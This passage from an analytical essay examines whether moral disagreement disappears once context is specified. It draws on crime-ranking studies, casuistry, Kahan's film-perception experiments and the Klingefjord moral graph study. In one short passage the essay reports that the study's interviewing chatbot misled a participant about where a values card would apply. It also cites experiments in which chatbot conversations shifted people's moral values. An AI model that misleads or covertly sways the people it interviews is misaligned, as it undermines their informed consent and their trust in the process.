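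The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since Robinson and colleagues also describe a continuum from high agreement on a small core to high disagreement elsewhere. They mainly dispute whether the core matters. Braman and colleagues argue that it has no bearing on any current policy debate. Robinson and colleagues answer that some reformers still want to abolish punishment, and will struggle because nearly everyone thinks serious wrongdoing deserves it.

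The contextual claim depends less on the size of the core than on what happens when researchers add facts to a disputed case. Robinson and colleagues predict that once a disputed fact has destroyed agreement, only removing that fact will restore it, and adding others will not. They challenge their critics to produce the same high agreement about the divisive offenses. If they are right, describing a prostitution case in more detail would not lead people to agree about it.

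This is only a prediction, and it is probably too strong as a general rule. If people disagree about how bad it was to steal the ashes because some think the owner treasured them, many of them may agree again once they learn that the owner was on the way to throw them in the trash. Disagreement should be harder to resolve when people weigh the same facts differently. Someone who thinks the state should not punish consensual sex will not change their mind after learning more about the room where it took place.

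Context does seem to explain the disagreement when a scenario is vague. According to *Disagreements about Justice* (2013), people who read ambiguous crime scenarios disagree about what happened but not about how blameworthy the offender is compared with others. This is what the contextual claim predicts. But the same chapter presents two studies of "true disagreements", in which agreement breaks down as the facts move away from the core.

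### Agreeing on cases while disagreeing on principles

Robinson and Kurzban obtained agreement on cases by starting from principles that people share. In their 1988 book *The Abuse of Casuistry*, the philosophers Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin described people who agreed on cases without sharing principles. Jonsen had been a member of a US national commission on the ethics of research on human subjects, which began in 1974, and Toulmin had been on its staff.

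According to Jonsen and Toulmin, the commissioners came from different professions and had different religious and philosophical views, but usually agreed about which kinds of research were acceptable. They disagreed about why, because each appealed to different principles. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that people can be more certain about particular cases than about the general principles that are supposed to justify their judgments. Klingefjord and colleagues hoped for something similar when they asked people for their values one context at a time.

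In an invented case, doctors want to take a little extra blood from a child during an operation, for research that won't benefit the child. The commission approves unanimously, but for different reasons. One commissioner approves because the parents have consented, another because the risk is tiny, and a third because the results could save other children.

Suppose the parents refuse. The first commissioner changes sides, while the third may still think that saving other children matters more. If the parents consent but the procedure is risky, the second commissioner objects and the first may not. The commissioners agreed on the original case because all three considerations supported the same decision. Specifying a case fully may therefore settle what to do about it without resolving a conflict that will reappear in the next case.

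If all three commissioners label the original case "acceptable", an AI system that learns from their verdicts could learn any principle that fits that label. Which one it learned will show only when it judges a case in which the parents refuse or the risk is high.

The commission's experience supports the contextual claim in one respect better than the crime rankings do, because nobody selected its topics to produce agreement. But the evidence is the recollection of two participants, who used it to argue for casuistry, the practice of reasoning from cases instead of principles. They may have remembered the agreements better than the disputes, and they didn't measure how much the commissioners disagreed before considering particular cases.

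Even if the recollection is accurate, other explanations are possible. The commissioners talked to each other for years, so argument may have brought them to agreement more than the details of the cases did. They also had to produce recommendations, which gave them a reason to compromise, and a member who privately objected to a proposal might have accepted it in return for a concession elsewhere. To separate these effects, researchers would have to ask people for private verdicts on a general question, then on detailed cases, before any discussion.

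The commissioners did agree on some principles. Their best-known document, the Belmont Report, sets out three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. These are so broad that people can accept all of them and still disagree about which should come first. The commissioners may therefore have disagreed about how to rank their principles, and many cases can be decided without ranking them.

### When viewers of the same film see different events

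The commissioners could agree on a case only if they accepted the same facts about it. Two American studies by Dan Kahan and his colleagues found that viewers with different values often disagreed about what a film showed, even though they had all watched the same event from the same angle.

*Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (Kahan, Hoffman and Braman, 2009) uses film from a police car of a high-speed chase, which an officer ended by ramming the fleeing driver's car. The crash paralyzed the driver, who sued, and the US Supreme Court sided with the officer. The majority thought that no reasonable juror who watched the film could doubt that the driver had endangered the public, but one justice who watched it disagreed.

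The researchers showed the film to a large and varied sample of Americans. Most of them saw it much as the Court's majority had, but Black viewers, liberals and people with egalitarian values were among those more likely to think that the driver had posed less of a danger or that the police had not been justified in ramming him.

These differences do not prove that values changed what people saw, because the groups may also have had different knowledge. Someone who has seen the police chase people over minor offenses may have a different idea of how dangerous such a chase is and who creates the danger. Showing everyone the same film can't remove such differences in experience.

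*They Saw a Protest*, which Kahan and four colleagues published in 2012, deals with this problem better because it used random assignment. All the participants watched the same film of police breaking up a demonstration. Half believed the demonstrators were protesting against abortion outside a clinic. The other half believed they were protesting outside a military recruitment center against the ban on openly gay and lesbian soldiers.

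Viewers who received the same description disagreed along cultural lines about basic facts, such as whether the demonstrators blocked or threatened people. Viewers with similar values also disagreed if they received different descriptions. Egalitarian viewers tended to see more obstruction by the supposed opponents of abortion, while viewers with more traditional, hierarchical values tended to see more by the supposed critics of the military. Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, differences in knowledge between the groups can't easily explain why each group saw the same crowd differently.

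The description of the protest was itself added context. Viewers learned from it which cause the demonstrators supported, and this affected how they interpreted everything else. The same process could explain why the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning raters widened when they saw the Reddit post a comment was replying to.

The viewers may have seen the same things but described them differently. A viewer who sympathizes with the protesters might notice that they blocked the entrance but deny it to defend them. Paying people for accurate answers about details that researchers can check, such as how long anyone stood in the doorway, would help separate honest perception from loyalty. Words like "blocked" and "threatened" are also partly evaluative, so two viewers may agree that a man shouted from a meter away but disagree about whether that was a threat.

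Whatever the mechanism, these results complicate the test of the contextual claim, because people who share a rule can still disagree about the facts it depends on. Suppose two groups agree that police may break up a protest if, and only if, it blocks an entrance. After watching the film, 70% of one group and 30% of the other say that the crowd blocked the entrance. Everyone applies the rule consistently, so the groups differ by 40 percentage points on whether the police were right.

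A researcher who asked viewers what they saw would find that different beliefs about the facts explained the whole gap. Under the variance formula, revealing the situation should then remove all of that disagreement, but the film has already revealed it. If viewers' values led them to see different facts, asking raters what situation they pictured can make a conflict of values look like a lack of context.

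Researchers could state the disputed fact, as in the proposed test with a cold and pneumonia, by telling some viewers that the crowd had blocked the entrance and others that it had not. If viewers who were told the same thing and believed it still disagreed, they would have to be disagreeing about when the police may act.

Outside an experiment, there is often nobody all raters trust to state the facts. A moderator reading a hostile conversation has to decide whether a remark was a joke, and a jury has to decide whether a driver was dangerous. More footage or a longer conversation would give them more evidence, but they would have to interpret that too.

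## Asking people for their values context by context

The experiments described so far asked people for verdicts, such as whether a comment was toxic or who was to blame. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, who made the contextual claim, asked people what a chatbot should attend to when it answers a particular message. They found so little conflict, even about abortion, that they concluded many value conflicts are illusory.

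### From an interview to a values card

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three messages that someone might send to ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what to do. In the second, a parent asked how to make a 10-year-old behave when he spent all his time on the computer instead of doing homework. In the third, someone asked what weapons the January 6 rioters had used.

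A GPT-4 chatbot interviewed participants about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. Many began with a rule or slogan, so the chatbot asked what good thing the rule protected, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it. Each time, it tried to find out what the person paid attention to when making such a choice.

The researchers define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might want it to be open and to allow an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because the person cares about intimacy for its own sake.

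The chatbot then wrote a values card with a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, lists signs of genuine curiosity and opportunities to guide people toward their passions. Participants could ask for changes until they were satisfied, and 97% ended up with a card. If an existing card seemed to express the same value, the software offered that one instead. This left 85 distinct values, and 95% of participants felt the shared card represented them well.

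A language model also described the morally important circumstances of each message in a short phrase, such as "When advising someone in distress". These phrases are the contexts in the study. When participants later judged one value wiser than another, their judgment applied only to the given context.

### Judging which value is wiser

The researchers call one value wiser than another if people who learn to choose by it no longer need the other one in that context. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the old value, or balance the old value with other concerns.

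It is hard to judge in the abstract whether one value is wiser than another, so GPT-4 picked out pairs of values in which one might be a wiser version of the other. For each pair, it wrote a story about someone who moved from one value to the other. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser, answering yes, no or "not sure". In one story, the narrator believes in discipline and sticks to routines, but feels exhausted and uninspired. After talking with a friend about astronomy, the narrator happily reads about it for hours and decides that curiosity works better than discipline. Participants agreed that this change was a gain in wisdom when motivation is the problem.

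When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the wiser one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the winning values, they used PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, which passes support along the arrows. If people judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, then D also benefits from the votes for A.

A value can therefore win without being the most popular. Sixty participants said they had had or considered an abortion. They expressed 20 values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in only 22% of their interviews. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes. The researchers count this as a success because the method brought out the values of people with relevant experience. But people with similar experience, responding to the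 same message, still named many different values. Any convergence came mostly from the later step, in which people judged the stories.

### Why the researchers found so little conflict

Klingefjord and colleagues give four reasons for the lack of conflict. The main one is that one of the opposing "values" is often a slogan, and the value behind it may not conflict with anything. The two values may also belong to different contexts. If a conflict is real, people can often find a third value that both sides consider wiser. If they can't, the researchers leave the pair out, so the graph makes no recommendation between them. This happened about 4% of the time.

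Context is only one of these four reasons, and the study did not measure how many conflicts each one removed. Even if the researchers are right about all four, the rule about slogans could have removed most of the apparent conflicts.

The 4% is also not the share of people who disagreed. If 75% of voters think a story shows a gain in wisdom and 25% do not, the majority is clear, but two randomly chosen voters would disagree 37.5% of the time. *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the trial by the researchers' own organization, the Meaning Alignment Institute, describes a stricter rule that dropped a pair if a substantial minority thought the arrow should point the other way or if the answers were too scattered. Under that rule, the researchers removed only 2 of the 71 pairs with enough votes because people disagreed about the direction. But 500 people who each read three stories can cast at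 most 1,500 votes, an average of 15 for each of the final 100 arrows. The researchers also did not check how many voters would give the same answer again, and Boerstler and colleagues found that people sometimes reverse their own choices on controversial cases.

Participants never voted on most pairs of values. If the 85 values were divided evenly among the three messages, there would be about 1,160 pairs within the same message, and the arrows would connect fewer than a tenth of them. A missing arrow doesn't mean people disagree. For instance, participants saw curiosity and a healthy family environment as separate goods and ranked neither above the other. But GPT-4 proposed only pairs in which one value could be an improved version of the other, so participants were less likely to be asked to compare directly opposed values.

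The Meaning Alignment Institute also reports many cases where a Republican and a Democrat chose different values but both judged a third value wiser than their own. The researchers found these cases by searching for any two people who fit the pattern. Just 100 members of each party would form 10,000 cross-party pairs, so many cases could turn up even if the pattern were uncommon. The share of cross-party pairs who agreed in this way would be better evidence.

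### What the design does to disagreement

Every participant responded to a specific message, so the study can't show whether people would have disagreed more without one. The researchers had little reason to test this, because they were building a guide for training AI systems and believe that values only make sense in relation to particular choices.

The researchers did run two comparison groups of 300 people on Pol.is, a website where participants vote on each other's statements. One group discussed rules for a chatbot in general, and the other discussed the message about abortion. They used these groups to compare how people felt about each process, not how much they disagreed. Comparing the votes would not have shown whether context reduces disagreement, because abortion is a more divisive topic than chatbot rules.

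One result suggests that the message mattered little. Participants saw a mixture of values that people had expressed for their own message and for the other two, and selected those that would be wise to consider in a reply. They chose 38.2% of the values from their own message and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations, which is what they want from a guide for AI. But if participants are as likely to choose a value from the question about weapons for a reply about abortion, holding the message fixed can't have done much to produce agreement. The software showed participants values similar to their own, so the result doesn't show that any value suits any message.

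The rule against slogans probably had a larger effect. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's explanation of the design, does not count "white supremacy" or "making the suckers pay" as values. The chatbot is supposed to look for a more relatable motive behind them, such as protecting one's community. A person who wants to keep refugees out and a person who wants to shelter them could then receive the same card, although they still disagree about the refugees.

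The researchers have good reasons for this rule. A slogan may express loyalty to a group more than anything the person cares about, and it gives a chatbot little guidance about how to reply. Political campaigns could also flood the process with slogans. Participants whose first answers were strongly ideological felt as well represented by their cards as other participants did, so the chatbot doesn't seem to have just overruled them. But Edelman and colleagues later acknowledged that a slogan can be shorthand for a complex position on something like community safety or child welfare. Removing such a slogan may also remove a real conflict.

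One published interview shows how this can happen. The participant first said that an abortion would be murder, and the chatbot eventually offered a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs. The participant approved of this for Christians but objected that encouraging Muslims or Buddhists in their faith "would be a violation of mine". The chatbot replied that the card would not guide conversations with all users. The participant objected again, then accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians".

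A dispute about how to treat people of other faiths had become a limit on where the card applies. This follows the contextual claim, but it didn't resolve the dispute, because the participant objected to what the chatbot would say to non-Christians. The chatbot's reassurance was also misleading, since the Meaning Alignment Institute wants to build one model that people around the world can consider wise.

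Asking for values instead of verdicts lowers disagreement in another way. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, people "will always disagree" about exactly how a chatbot should respond, but agree much more about what it should take into account. Two participants might both want the girl to talk to someone with more life experience, even if one imagines a pastor and the other a doctor at an abortion clinic. This is the reverse of what happened on the US research commission, whose members agreed on cases without sharing principles.

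The researchers favor values over preferences because people's preferences depend on the options they know about, and because a value can guide a chatbot through questions nobody has asked yet. This makes sense for training a chatbot. But the same report says Republicans and Democrats agreed on the values "despite having different views about abortion itself", so the conflict over abortion remained.

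Studies that ask for verdicts find plenty of disagreement. *Understanding Moral Disagreement Through Data* describes a survey in which people in the United States rated how immoral various scenarios were, from 0 to 5. Many scenarios produced almost as much disagreement as random answers would, and 26% of all ratings were either 0 or 5. But if each scenario had that share of extreme ratings, split evenly between 0 and 5, two randomly chosen people would give opposite extremes only about 3% of the time.

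### Stories that argue for one side

The stories may also have persuaded participants, since GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. It could just as easily have written the reverse, about someone who followed every new interest, never finished anything, and found that discipline made learning more satisfying. Klingefjord and colleagues, however, compare the stories to public deliberation, in which people learn from each other before they vote, and 70.3% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values.

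Showing half of the participants the reversed story would reveal how much the writing mattered. If most people also saw a gain in wisdom when the narrator moved from curiosity to discipline, their votes would reflect how convincing the stories were. The researchers acknowledge they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Before the trial, they also worried that the interviewing chatbot might "lead the witness" by suggesting values that people don't hold.

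Two later experiments make this worry more plausible. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) had people rate eight immoral events, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, and talk to a chatbot. They rated the events again 14 to 16 days later. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people answered a questionnaire about their values before and after discussing a dilemma with a language model, and their priorities temporarily shifted toward personal concerns. Neither experiment used the moral graph interview, and a shift in values does not necessarily reduce disagreement. But an interview that asks for personal stories might change people's values as well as record them. Researchers could check this by measuring participants' values before the interview.

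The survey results are also weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. Participants saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. An appendix to the paper describes this as people endorsing the wiser value ahead of their own. But participants could accept the result as fair and still think their own value was wiser.

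### Later work on the method

No independent team appears to have repeated the moral graph study by October 2026, and the original group has turned to other work. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were training a model on a new, larger graph, and in *Wise AI*, Klingefjord sought funding to create training data for an open model. Edelman and colleagues describe the original results again but report no new trial, and they list larger and more diverse populations as an open question. The original sample was entirely American, so it can't show whether the method would find agreement across countries.

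In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), more than 1,200 people per scenario chose which of two values should come first. Their trade-offs depended on the scenario rather than following a single ranking with some random error. This supports Klingefjord and colleagues' view that values are contextual, but people whose priorities change between scenarios may still disagree with each other in every scenario.

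The same study also mapped where moral conflict was greatest, defining conflict as a person changing their choice when the options came in a different order. This is closer to ambiguity than to disagreement. Participants took an average of nine seconds longer over such choices, as we might expect if they were torn.

Interviewing people about the same problem doesn't always lead to convergence. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) interviewed people about how they decide who should receive a kidney, and found that they reached their decisions in different ways. The researchers warned that this makes it hard to combine people's preferences into one policy. They did not filter the answers through a definition of values or look for a wiser value that everyone could accept, so the differences remained visible.

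### Could any evidence refute the claim?

When people still disagree after reading the same account, a defender of the contextual claim can say that the account left something out. This reply is useful if the defender names the missing detail before anyone collects new ratings. Researchers can then add that detail to the account and check whether raters agree more, as in the proposed test with a cold and pneumonia.

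Researchers can also add details in stages and see whether disagreement levels off. If it levels off well above the rate at which raters contradict themselves, more details of the same kind are unlikely to remove the remaining disagreement. A new kind of detail might still help, but anyone who argues this would have to say what the detail is and why it should matter.

The same standard should apply to critics. Someone who believes values cause most conflicts could dismiss every agreement by saying the added detail made the case too easy. No evidence could refute that position either. Both sides should say in advance which cases would count as a fair test.

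Cycles in a moral graph can be a warning sign that groups are fighting for their own interests. The researchers expected such groups to each call their own value wiser, which would create arrows that lead from one value to the next and back to the first. They found only one small cycle.

However, a graph built by majority vote can have no cycles even when people are deeply divided. Suppose 60% of people consider X wiser than Y and Y wiser than Z, while the other 40% hold the opposite view. The arrows run from Z to Y to X, yet two randomly chosen people disagree about any given pair 48% of the time. The stricter rule in the Meaning Alignment Institute's report might catch this division, but only by removing the pairs from the graph.

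The Meaning Alignment Institute suggested deleting votes connected to a cycle, so that the powerful couldn't use the process against the powerless. That precaution is sensible for a system that will guide a chatbot, but a researcher who wants to know whether conflicts disappear would need to keep those votes.

### When the rater's own culture counts as context

A defender can also reply that people who read the same message are still in different contexts because their cultures and lives differ. Klingefjord and colleagues' example of the city and the small town suggests this reading.

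This reply would make almost all disagreement count as contextual, whatever the data. In the variance formula, C stood for the situation that a rater imagines. If C also includes the rater's culture, upbringing and convictions, fixing C leaves almost nothing that could make two raters disagree. The term E[Var(Y | C)] then contains little more than each rater's own inconsistency, and all other disagreement falls under Var(E[Y | C]), the part due to context. For example, if two people disagreed because each despised the other's religion, their conflict would count as contextual.

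The contextual claim therefore has three versions that people can easily confuse:

- In the weak version, context changes people's verdicts. Nearly every experiment on comments and vignettes supports this, but it is compatible with any amount of disagreement.
- In the strong version, people who know the same situation agree, apart from slips and different readings of the question. This version could turn out to be false. It holds for some disputes, such as those over ambiguous sentences, but fails as a general rule, because many raters still disagreed after reading whole threads or full stories.
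- In the definitional version, whatever makes people disagree counts as part of their context. No result could refute this, but it also gives a developer nothing to do, since nobody can supply raters with a shared upbringing.

One way to test the reply about culture is to predict that people from the same culture will agree about the same item. The ratings of offensive comments from 21 countries don't support this prediction, because they varied far more between individuals than between countries.

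Another prediction, which seems closer to what Klingefjord and colleagues mean, is that people from different places will agree once they judge the same place. To test this in the noisy party example, researchers could ask both city dwellers and villagers whether they would report a party on a city street and one on a village street. The table shows three hypothetical patterns of answers.

| What determines the answer | City rater, city street | City rater, village street | Village rater, city street | Village rater, village street |
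|---|---|---|---|---|
| The street | 80% | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| The rater's background | 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Both equally | 80% | 55% | 55% | 30% |

If researchers ask people only about their own street, they will find 80% and 30% in every row. They can tell the patterns apart only by also asking each group about the other's street. In the first row, the groups only appear to disagree, as the contextual claim says, while in the second they disagree about every street. The moral graph study offered everyone the same messages, so it could have separated these patterns by also collecting verdicts and comparing the groups' answers.

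### Appropriateness depends on the community too

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) would lead us to expect roughly the third row. Context matters in this theory, since people behave differently at the office and at home, and a comedy-writing assistant should not talk like a customer-service agent. But what is appropriate also depends on a community's norms, which the paper traces to shared patterns of approval and disapproval. Such norms are often arbitrary, so two communities may judge the same joke in the same setting differently even though neither has missed a fact.

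Leibo and colleagues argue that societies function "despite containing substantial internal misalignment that cannot be argued away". They reject the idea that all disagreement comes from misunderstanding a goal that everyone would share if they thought clearly enough. People who want different things can live together because they have ways to settle or prevent conflicts, such as norms and laws. Trying to align everyone could do harm if it means one group imposes its values on the others.

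The two approaches differ less in practice than in theory. When a conflict can't be reconciled, Klingefjord and colleagues suggest voting or giving people separate models, both of which accommodate disagreement without resolving it. They expect to need these measures rarely, whereas Leibo and colleagues treat lasting disagreement as a normal part of social life.

Leibo and colleagues also point out that some norms are hard to put into words, such as how close to stand during a conversation. Community members recognize a violation when they see one, but an outsider could misjudge the scene even after reading a detailed description of it. This partly supports the contextual claim, because the outsider lacks knowledge and may not hold opposing values. But neither a longer description nor a values card could easily supply that knowledge.

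Their view comes from theory rather than an experiment with raters, and it can become true by definition if researchers draw the boundaries of a community around people who already agree. To test it, researchers would have to choose the communities first, such as members of a comedy forum and a technical support forum, and ask both groups to judge the same joke in each forum. If both groups welcomed the joke in the comedy forum and objected to it in the support forum, the setting alone would explain their verdicts. If the groups disagreed about the joke in either forum, knowing the setting would not have been enough to make them agree.
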